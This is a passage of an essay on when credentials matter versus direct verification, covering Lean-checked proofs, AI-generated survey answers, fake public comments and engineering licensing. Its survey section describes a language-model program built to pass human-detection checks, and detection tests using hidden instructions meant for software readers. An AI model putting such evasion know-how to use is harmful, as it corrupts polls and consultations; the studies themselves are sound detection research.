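Neither experiment shows that names are uninformative. Famous researchers may well write better papers on average, and a hurried reviewer might reasonably rely on that. *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2022) offers some evidence against relying on names. It studied a large machine-learning conference that began hiding them in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell. Papers rejected after the change received fewer citations than those rejected before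 it, which suggests that reviewers got better at spotting weak papers once they could not see who wrote them. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and other things changed between those years, so I would not put much weight on the size of the effect.

 

All of these studies concern reviewers who read the whole paper. arXiv's moderators instead decide whether to look at a paper by someone with no record, and an author's name may be more or less useful for that decision than it was in these studies.

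### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, it is increasingly possible to check a result without considering who wrote it. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant described by the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Lean* (2026), lets people or machines write definitions, a statement and a proof in enough detail for a computer to check. A relatively small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

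Checking proofs by computer reduces the need for credentials. A reviewer who needs a month to check a long proof has to care whether it comes from a crank. When a computer can check it, a venue can test a thousand proofs to find one that works, regardless of who sent them.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper signed by its AI model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space linearly, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it that the operator never moves anything out of. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finitely many dimensions, every operator on a complex space maps some line to itself, and that line is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds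 in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. Claude proved that it does not by constructing an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the trivial ones (the zero point and the whole space).

The Lean version of the proof is 3,753 lines long. Within days, an outside group, Go Check Yourself, rebuilt it from the source files and ran it through three different checkers, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The group also looked for unproved steps and unusual axioms and found neither, and none of these checks required anyone to judge whether Claude is a competent mathematician.

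Credentials would have been a bad guide here. In 2023 Per Enflo posted a preprint on arXiv arguing that every operator of this kind does have an invariant subspace. Enflo had about the best record anyone could have on this question, having built one of the first counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces, in the 1980s. Claude's theorem contradicts the preprint. But arXiv does not let authors list an AI tool as an author, so it would not have accepted a paper signed only by Claude. This is a single case, which I picked because it is striking, and most papers by people with Enflo's record are presumably right.

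### What people still have to check

Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to read that statement and decide whether it is the one mathematicians care about, and small differences matter. If the word "closed" (roughly, containing all its limit points) were missing from the definition of a subspace, Claude's theorem would be false, because every operator on such a space has invariant subspaces that are not closed. If the statement were about Banach spaces in general, it would be true, but it would have been known for about forty years. Go Check Yourself unfolded the Lean definitions to rule out both possibilities.

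That was manageable because the invariant subspace problem takes a few lines to state. OpenAI's proof of October 2026 is harder to assess in this respect. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. To understand this, a reader has to decide whether the formal definitions capture what physicists mean by such a theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open later that month.

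Most people cannot judge the definitions themselves, so they have to trust the five experts on the basis of their credentials. This makes credentials necessary again, but for the people who read the statement rather than for the author.

The same committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker could not have caught this, because borrowing an idea does not affect whether a proof is valid. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a similar dispute followed. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) says that nobody should forget Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, who had spent years getting closer to a solution. Named authors have a reason to look for missing citations, because omissions hurt their reputations. This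 is a modest argument for keeping people answerable for papers even when a computer has checked them.

Understanding a result is a separate task from checking it or endorsing its authors. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. He released millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. The invariant subspace proof is short enough that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already written a walkthrough for human readers.

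Proof checking would also do little about arXiv's complaint. Boboris and Dietterich are mainly worried about papers of low value, including what arXiv calls "thin papers of narrow scope" and single studies that authors have split into several articles. A machine can prove any number of trivial theorems, and Lean will accept them all. Moderators would still need some way to choose which correct papers are worth reading.

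### Fields with no such check

Proof checkers can verify results in pure mathematics and much of theoretical computer science, if someone writes a formal version. If a paper presents a puzzle solution or a faster program, a reader can try it. Reviewers can partly check computational work by rerunning the code to see whether it gives the published numbers, but this does not show that the experiment was sensible. GPT-6 Astra's pilot study for Epoch AI used a badly chosen token budget, and a second run would presumably have produced the same misleading finding.

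Laboratory science, medicine and most social science have nothing comparable. Their papers report events outside the paper, so checking them properly means repeating the work, which can cost as much as the original study. Shared data and code help catch mistakes in the analysis, but they are much less useful for detecting made-up data, since invented measurements can come with working code that reproduces every figure in the paper.

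## Surveys and public consultations: where the number of people is what counts

A reader can check a program or a formal proof without knowing who wrote it, but an answer to an opinion survey is useful only as evidence of what a particular person thinks. If a pollster asks whether the government should build more nuclear power stations, a language model's "yes" is not evidence of anyone's opinion, however well the model explains it.

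A model might guess the public's views correctly, but its guesses rest on what people said in the past, so they are a poor way to find out whether people have changed their minds. Machine answers also make a poll look more precise than it is. If 500 of a poll's 1,000 answers come from machines and the pollster doesn't know, the pollster would report a margin of error of about 3 points, when the correct margin for 500 people is a little over 4.

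A survey counts people, so the competence and good record that matter so much for code and papers are irrelevant to it. The pollster needs to know that each respondent is human and answers once. A Sybil attack does more harm to a survey than to an open-source project, because fifty false respondents change the result, while a bad patch sent from fifty false accounts only wastes a maintainer's time.

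### An artificial survey respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program to test whether survey researchers could still recognise a machine, and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program first invents a person at random, with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party. It then reads each question from the survey page and passes it to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, along with the person's details and all earlier answers. The model also receives a general prompt of about 500 words, with instructions to stay consistent and imitate human limits. A second part of the program enters the answer, with pauses for reading, mouse movements, and typing errors that it corrects.

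Researchers put attention checks in surveys, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch people who are not reading. Westwood ran the program through 20 published checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. Completing a survey cost about five cents, and Westwood gives $1.50 as a standard payment.

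To save time, Westwood generated most of these answers without the part of the program that types and moves the mouse. The 99.8% therefore measures the program's answers, and is weak evidence of whether a platform that records typing would have caught it. The program also did not have to join and keep an account with a commercial panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for money.

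Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader. If one candidate leads by a share *d* among *n* respondents, slightly more than *n* × *d* added answers for the other candidate reverse the order. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is 16 people. The low numbers partly reflect how little a narrow lead means, but 55 to 97 false answers would have put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error.

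A fraudster who only wants the fee can bias a study too. Westwood ran the program through a well-known experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a country that is not a democracy. The program usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers favoured that hypothesis by 22 percentage points more than the original human participants' answers did. This exaggerated the effect the researcher hoped to find, whereas careless people mostly add random noise, which tends to hide a real effect.

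### How many respondents are machines

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested Westwood's warning on real panels in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. These used typing patterns, instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read, a task most people can't do, and reCAPTCHA, Google's check for bots. The researchers then gave the survey to between 76 and 205 respondents from each of seven sources.

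| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Some of the failures on every platform probably came from people who pasted text or looked up answers, so the table does not show the share of machines.

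The tests also caught agents running an improved version of Westwood's prompt every time, unless a human helped. They caught all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh expert knew the tests and could practise on them. That expert's agent evaded every test it attempted, though it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Anyone doing this for the fee would lose money, but the cost would matter little to someone who wanted to move a poll. At that price, 52 answers would cost about $324, though the attacker would still have to get 52 accounts into the sample.

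*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, was a larger study and found even fewer agents. It covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, and estimated that agents made up 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on each of the others. Gordon suspects that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were of poor quality, whereas real chatbots beat humans on most measures.

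Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. It also reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot examine the detector. The trial was small, so the true rate of false alarms could still be over 2%. The detector might also miss an agent unlike the five in the trial. Still, Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities and published their tests, also found that Mechanical Turk was far worse than the rest and Prolific was the best.

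### Real panel members who paste in answers

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to help with their answers from agents that complete a survey when given a link, and from agents that maintain their own accounts on a panel. Westwood demonstrated only an agent that was given a link. PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected the critique, whose authors include Gordon and a former adviser to Prolific, but the distinction is a good one. An identity check can make it hard to run a hundred false accounts, but it does not stop a real panel member from delegating the answers, for example by pasting questions into ChatGPT.

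Estimates of how many people do this vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

- About a third of survey takers said they had used AI to answer questions, according to Zulkey (2024), although their platform, Prolific, promises to vet its users.
- Some 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 submitted text that their keystrokes could not have produced, as *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports. This suggests AI or some other outside help.
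- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, mainly from copying and pasting.
- In a Prolific pilot that *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes, 45% copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. When the same team blocked pasting in a later study, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

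People who say they have ever used AI may not have used it in a particular survey, and people copy text for other reasons. The keystroke study is probably the best guide to AI use on Prolific in 2025, because its researchers compared each suspicious answer with what the person had typed. The participants they caught scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so discarding the worst answers would not have removed theirs. In simulations, cheating at the rate they found shrank the measured effects by 10% and raised the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

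Some of these answers are still useful, because someone who has a model tidy the grammar is still reporting their own opinion. Xu and Malkin point out that the researcher cannot tell this person from one who let the model invent the opinion. Preventing AI use may be easier than sorting the answers afterwards. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it, although a fall from four people to none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

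### What verified panels have achieved

Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, says people go through "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 other checks before they join. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes checks of phone numbers, public records and location. These two companies had the lowest failure rates in the table above, but the panels also differ in pay, recruitment and how they treat bad work. Nobody has randomly assigned identity checks to some panel members and not others, so the effect of the checks alone is unknown.

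An account can also change hands after its owner passes the check. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker numbers. Many apparent bots on Mechanical Turk turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the fee. A pollster studying Americans has to discard these people's answers as well as any from machines.

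Machine responses can ruin a survey that anyone can enter. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers shared openly in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks and received 2,334 during the fourth, most of them suspected machine work. Even a weak check on who could take part would have helped, because the attack depended on volume.

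### The net neutrality consultation

Governments also ask the public for views, but there it is less clear how much the number of replies matters. A US federal agency that proposes a rule must usually publish it and let anyone comment. The former officials Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the agency has to consider the relevant points, but the law does not require it to consider how many people made them.

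People fake comments because large numbers impress politicians and reporters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster access to them. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

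Broadband for America, a group funded by the broadband industry, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing net neutrality. There were fake comments in favour of net neutrality too. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million, and the investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

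The industry campaign hired marketing companies to find supporters. According to Law & Crime, these companies offered people rewards for their personal details, from discounted children's films to trials of "male enhancement products", and were supposed to ask them whether they opposed net neutrality. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already held and reported that those people had agreed. One company used details stolen in a data breach. One comment used the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier. Three of the companies paid $4.4 million in settlements. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law.

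A check that only compared names and addresses with a list of residents would have passed many of these comments, because the details belonged to real people. To catch them, the FCC would have needed to contact each named person or require each commenter to prove their identity. Producing the comments didn't require AI, and much of the text came from templates. A sentence with eight slots and three phrases for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but analysts could recognise them afterwards because they all share a structure.

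### Comments without a template

Max Weiss showed in October 2019 that a language model could remove this clue. The federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on previous comments. A program then submitted 1,001 generated comments over four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the website received. Weiss later withdrew the generated comments. In a separate test, 108 people tried to tell the machine comments from human ones and were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

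Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. Six years later, Westwood's program could enter answers on pages protected by reCAPTCHA. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Febrizio (2023) argued that ChatGPT was unlikely to create new problems for federal consultations because of how agencies already handled comments. That is plausible where officials read comments for their substance, but less so where a board responds to how many people object.

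In 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing fees on new gas heaters and rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing. Agency staff asked a few of the supposed senders to confirm their messages. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages. Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the emails were fake, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The board had also been threatened with legal action, and about 250 people came to its meeting, so the emails may not have decided the vote.

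### Judging arguments and sampling people

An agency that wants information can judge comments by their arguments, without requiring a credential. For example, officials can check a claim that a rule would make a common medical device illegal, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This works less well for testimony. Weiss's program produced comments about personal experience of Medicaid, and such a story is evidence only if somebody lived it. Officials could reasonably read anonymous arguments but contact the author before relying on a personal account.

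Counting comments is a bad way to measure opinion even when every comment is genuine, because people with strong views are more likely to write. The public count on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, was also very easy to inflate. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found that reporters had cited 500,000 comments on one proposal about research grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

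An agency that needs to know how many people support a rule would do better to commission a survey that invites people by post. The organisers write to randomly chosen addresses, so a stranger with a thousand accounts cannot volunteer. Westwood thinks this kind of sample is probably immune to his attack. If the questionnaire is online, someone who receives the letter can still ask a chatbot for answers. Interviewing people at their homes would largely prevent this. Both methods cost more than an online panel. Gordon argues that in-person samples are typically less diverse, which is a fair objection to testing students on a campus but a weaker one to visiting randomly chosen homes.

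Identity checks are cheaper than interviewers, but they may drive real people away. Westwood warns about privacy, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects. Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave a survey at the identity check, or whether they think differently from those who stay. Suppose 48% of the public supports a policy, and 2% of a poll's answers come from machines that all say yes. The poll shows 49%. Then suppose an identity check removes every machine but also drives away a fifth of the people. If 60% of those who leave support the policy, compared with 45% of those who stay, the poll shows 45%, which is an error of three points instead of one.

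Pollsters can correct for some of this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, such as the young. That does not help if the people who left differ in something the pollster never recorded, such as distrust of the government. The problem could be severe in a consultation like the Census Bureau's recent one, which included a proposal to leave undocumented immigrants out of the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states. Undocumented immigrants have an obvious interest in the proposal, but also good reason not to give their names to a federal agency.

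## Engineering licences and the failed attempt to extend them to software

People who drive over a bridge need to know more about its designer than a pollster needs to know about a respondent, and they cannot choose a different designer. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the US licensing examinations, gives this as the reason for licensing engineers in *Why Licensure Matters*. The licence certifies some competence and gives the state a named person to discipline if the bridge fails.

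### How an engineer gets a licence

Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, because water speculators with no training were calling themselves engineers, as Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) recount in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*. Every state now has such a law. The details differ, but Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, describe a model law with these requirements:

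1. A four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme.
2. An eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, usually taken in the last year of college.
3. Four years of acceptable experience, normally under a licensed engineer.
4. A second examination, on the principles and practice of one branch of engineering.
5. Written recommendations from other licensed engineers.

The last requirement is a form of vouching, usually by people who have had years to watch the candidate work. In most states the licence reads "Professional Engineer" without naming a branch of engineering. Engineers have to judge for themselves whether they are competent to take on a job, and the state can fine them or revoke their licence if they judge badly.

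### The seal and responsible charge

A licensed engineer puts a seal on drawings and other documents before a client or a state agency relies on them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), a report on a fatal gas accident, explains that a seal means a qualified engineer "developed or reviewed" the document. The engineer also takes responsibility for its accuracy and completeness. Only the person who authorises the design needs a licence, so junior staff, an overseas contractor or a computer program can do all the drawing.

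A rule called responsible charge stops engineers from selling their signatures. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, sets out what the rule requires when an engineer uses AI. The engineer must personally know the project's scope, needs and limitations, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The engineer must also keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and the software's inputs and outputs.

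Delegation is therefore legal and expected. Unlike a pollster, an engineering board does not mind who or what did the work, as long as one accountable person understands it.

### Why most engineers have no licence

According to Hur and colleagues, employers largely opposed strict licensing but accepted it on the condition that they could use unlicensed people for most tasks. Nearly all states still exempt engineers who work for industrial companies or the federal government. The licence mainly applies to people who sell engineering services directly to the public, or who sign off on designs for buildings, roads and other works that a state agency must approve.

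Most engineers never get a licence. Hur and colleagues report that 44% of civil engineers had one in 1995 and 31% in 2012. The figures come from different sources, so part of the fall may be due to different counting methods. Among electrical and industrial engineers, the licensed share was 8% or 9% in both years.

### An examination for software engineers

Texas licensed its first software engineer, Don Bagert, in 1998 and later licensed more than 60 others based on their experience, according to *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012), written by the then president of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, as *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) points out. The argument for licensing was that a mistake in the software could kill someone,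 just as a mistake in those parts could.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society, decided in May 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted to license them to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do that, according to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an explanation of the decision. Software had no equivalent of a building code, and no agreed way to say whether a program was structurally sound. The ACM also suspected that licensing bodies wanted the fees, since traditional engineering was attracting fewer people than programming.

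Some members of the panel disagreed. They thought states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM should help the states do it well, and some of them hoped that licensing would push the field to mature. The majority feared that the ACM's help would mislead the public into believing that somebody knew how to guarantee that software was safe.

Knight and Leveson chaired a later ACM task force on safety-critical software, which unanimously rejected licensing under the existing system. Many of their objections were practical. The fundamentals examination tested chemistry and thermodynamics, which a programmer rarely needs. NCEES would add a version for a new subject only if at least 100 accredited university departments taught it, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate degree in software engineering. Candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so every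 question had to be multiple choice with one demonstrably correct answer. Knight and Leveson also predicted that nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software would be exempt as an employee of a company or the government.

In 2006 Texas began requiring every applicant to pass an examination. None existed for software, so a software engineer had to pass one in another branch of engineering. The engineers' societies and the Texas board set out to create a software examination. Ten state boards wrote letters of support, and NCEES approved its development, which started with a survey of practitioners to choose the topics. NCEES first gave the examination in April 2013.

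Over the first five annual sittings, 81 people took it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it decided to drop this one after April 2019. NSPE compared it with other examinations that candidates could take only once a year:

| Examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
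|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

### Why so few people took it

The exam attracted few candidates, probably because hardly anyone needed to pass it. Wittliff wrote that supporters of licensing did not intend to "tamper with industry-exemption statutes", so a programmer at a company that made heart monitors could do the same job with or without a licence. Tim Miller, who ran examinations at NCEES, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if the state boards were not regulating the profession.

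However, chemical engineers in industry are generally exempt too, and 317 people took the chemical engineering examination in 2017, although there are far fewer chemical engineers than software developers. Something other than the exemption must also have mattered. Accredited degrees and a fundamentals examination specific to chemical engineering had existed for a long time, so a student could take the first step towards a licence before leaving college. Miller suspected that people with software degrees were not taking even that first examination, which would make them unlikely to take the second four years later.

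The ACM's point about the lack of an agreed body of knowledge explains less of the low turnout. NCEES did write an examination, and nothing indicates that people stayed away because they thought the questions were bad. The ACM's point is a better reason to doubt what a pass would have proved. The 81 candidates were too few to show whether those who passed went on to write safer programs.

Employers showed little interest, and Wittliff reports resistance from companies whose staff might have needed licences. Software engineers seemed keener. NCEES cites a survey by the IEEE Computer Society, one of the examination's backers, in which two-thirds of those working in industry supported having the examination. But agreeing with a survey question takes much less effort than getting a licence, which takes years. A licence may not have raised their pay much either. Hur and colleagues found that stricter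 licensing rules had only small effects on engineers' pay, though they compared the rules in each state and did not know which engineers held licences.

The lack of a legal duty was probably the main cause of the failure, because such a duty would have created the demand from employers that the societies did not create in more than a decade of effort. But a law would not have answered the ACM's objection, since it would have made large numbers of people pass a test that nobody had shown to predict anything.

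### Proposals to license AI engineers

The engineers' societies now make a similar argument about AI. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It represents licensed engineers, who would gain status and perhaps work from such a rule. NSPE also wants states to end the exemptions for industry. If those exemptions remain, the new rule could fail in the same way as the software examination.

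Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has a more detailed plan. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes that legislatures forbid anyone to build AI without a licence, and *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) applies the requirement to commercial AI products. A body of AI engineers would decide which degrees, examinations and experience to require and would write binding codes of practice. Professional boards could fine engineers, suspend them or revoke their licences, and people harmed by careless work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

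This plan would make the licence a legal requirement, which deals with the main reason the software examination failed. It must still answer the ACM's other objections. Knight and Leveson asked whether someone who uses a spreadsheet or designs a web page is practising software engineering, and it is at least as hard to say who "builds" an AI system. Sharma would leave that definition to the licensing body, which could update it as the technology changes. Sharma answers the objection that AI has no settled standards by arguing that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. An early rule might require engineers to check training data for privacy violations, or to attack their own system to find failures before releasing it.

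The two sides differ most over malpractice. Courts had refused to hold software engineers liable for it, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson feared that licensing would change this, and that juries and insurers, who are not engineers, would then decide what good engineering is. Sharma wants engineers to be liable, and expects courts to judge them by their own profession's standards, with expert witnesses to explain those standards. Employers would probably pay for the insurance.

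Sharma also expects a licence to protect engineers who refuse an unsafe order, since they could point out that obeying might end their career. That seems right if most of their colleagues would refuse too, but the protection is weak if the company can easily find another licence holder who will agree.

Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, sees the appeal of licensing AI engineers but doubts that it is feasible. Even a feasible licence would restrict only who may build AI systems, and would do little about people who use those systems to send poor patches and papers to volunteers.

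### AI-made drawings under an engineer's seal

Engineering boards have so far treated AI as another kind of assistant. NCEES adopted a position statement on responsible AI use (*Licensure Exchange*, 2025). In January 2026 Idaho's board sent the statement to its licence holders in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), adding that the statement was not law in Idaho and that the use of AI to generate plans had noticeably increased across the country. In Canada, *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports using AI responsibly. Under North Carolina's rule, the engineer keeps complete responsibility "regardless of the degree of AI assistance".

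A sealed drawing may be entirely machine-made. The seal identifies whom a city can hold responsible, which is useful only if the engineer really reviewed the drawing. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly review and approve something an algorithm produced, and warns against stamping drawings "without meaningful oversight".

An engineer's time limits how many drawings they can check properly. If a proper check takes four hours, an engineer who does nothing else in a 40-hour week can check ten. If AI lets the firm produce 50 drawings a week and the same engineer seals them all, each gets an average of 48 minutes. The firm can hire four more reviewers, but then it loses much of what it saved by using AI.

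Liability should discourage the engineer from sealing all 50, but it may not be strong enough. Suppose one drawing in 500 contains a serious error that a full check would catch, investigators trace one in five of these errors back to the engineer, and the penalty is then $200,000. Skipping the check adds an expected penalty of $80 per drawing. If the check takes four hours of the engineer's time, worth $400, skipping it saves money unless the penalty exceeds $1 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the threat of losing a licence may matter more than a fine. An engineer with thirty years left to work could easily lose $1 million in earnings. Insurance further weakens the effect of fines and damages because the insurer pays most of them.

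One answer is that engineers have always relied on things they did not make. A 2011 presentation, *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, compares software components from unlicensed people to imported steel, which licensed civil engineers routinely specify. The comparison is only partly convincing. A laboratory can test a batch of steel against a published standard, and the next batch should be much the same. A building design is usually a one-off, so the engineer's review may be its only test before construction.

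Boards could check fairly cheaply whether engineers really review the drawings they seal. North Carolina already expects engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions, so a board could pick a few sealed drawings at random and interview the engineer about each. It could start with the engineers who seal the most. Written records would be weaker evidence, since AI can write those too.

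A drawing with a forged seal skips the engineer's review. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) reports that fraudulent seals and documents are a growing problem but gives no count. As with the fake net neutrality comments, an official who looks up the name will find a real person, in this case a licensed engineer, but will not learn whether that engineer ever saw the drawing.

The profession has not settled these questions. As of October 2026, a working group described in NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) was still collecting views on liability and AI agents from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers.

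### Whether licensing makes engineering safer

The best-documented case for requiring an engineer's seal is a gas disaster on a project that had none. In September 2018 a contractor for Columbia Gas was replacing an old gas main in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Regulator stations lowered the pressure of gas entering the local network from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. The regulators adjusted to the pressure measured through sensing lines, which were still attached to the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell, and the regulators opened until high-pressure gas flowed into people's homes. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent at least 21 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

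The engineer who drew up the plan had no licence, and Massachusetts did not require one for work at a public utility. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines. The NTSB concluded that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission.

That judgement combines two remedies. The department that looked after the regulators had maps showing the control lines, but nobody had asked it to review the plan. Sending it the plan might have been enough. But a licensed engineer with a career at stake would have had a stronger reason to ask what the old main was connected to.

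Massachusetts ended its exemption for utilities (Boykin, NSPE). In October 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked the 31 states that exempted natural gas projects to do the same. Researchers could use these differences between states to help answer the safety question, by comparing gas accidents before and after each state changed its rule. Serious accidents are rare, so researchers would probably also need to count near misses and design errors.

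No such comparison seems to exist. NSPE's *Responsible Licensure* asks whether anyone can doubt that things would be far worse without licensing, which appeals to common sense, not evidence. That is reasonable for bridges, because the public cannot judge their design, but it doesn't show how much safety a legislature would gain by licensing one more group of engineers. The study by Hur and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it examined pay and working hours, not accidents. Researchers have measured the quality of licensed work more directly in other occupations, such as teaching and midwifery.

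### Mats Järlström and the yellow light

The harm done by excluding people is easier to illustrate. In 2013 a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught the wife of Mats Järlström. Järlström, who had a degree in electrical engineering but no state licence, looked up the formula that traffic engineers used to time yellow lights and noticed that it left out turning drivers. They have to slow down before they cross, so they need a longer yellow light. Järlström worked out a corrected formula and presented it at a national conference of the Institute of Transportation Engineers.

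He also wrote to Oregon's engineering board, which investigated him for two years and fined him $500. Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis. NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation* attributes the fine to his calling himself an engineer. Wilson (2019), in *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit*, adds that the board forbade him to discuss traffic lights in public without a licence, threatening further fines and up to a year in jail. Wilson wrote for the Institute for Justice, which represented Järlström in court. The Register (2019), in *Oregon can't stop people from calling themselves engineers*, mentions both his use of the title and his mathematics.

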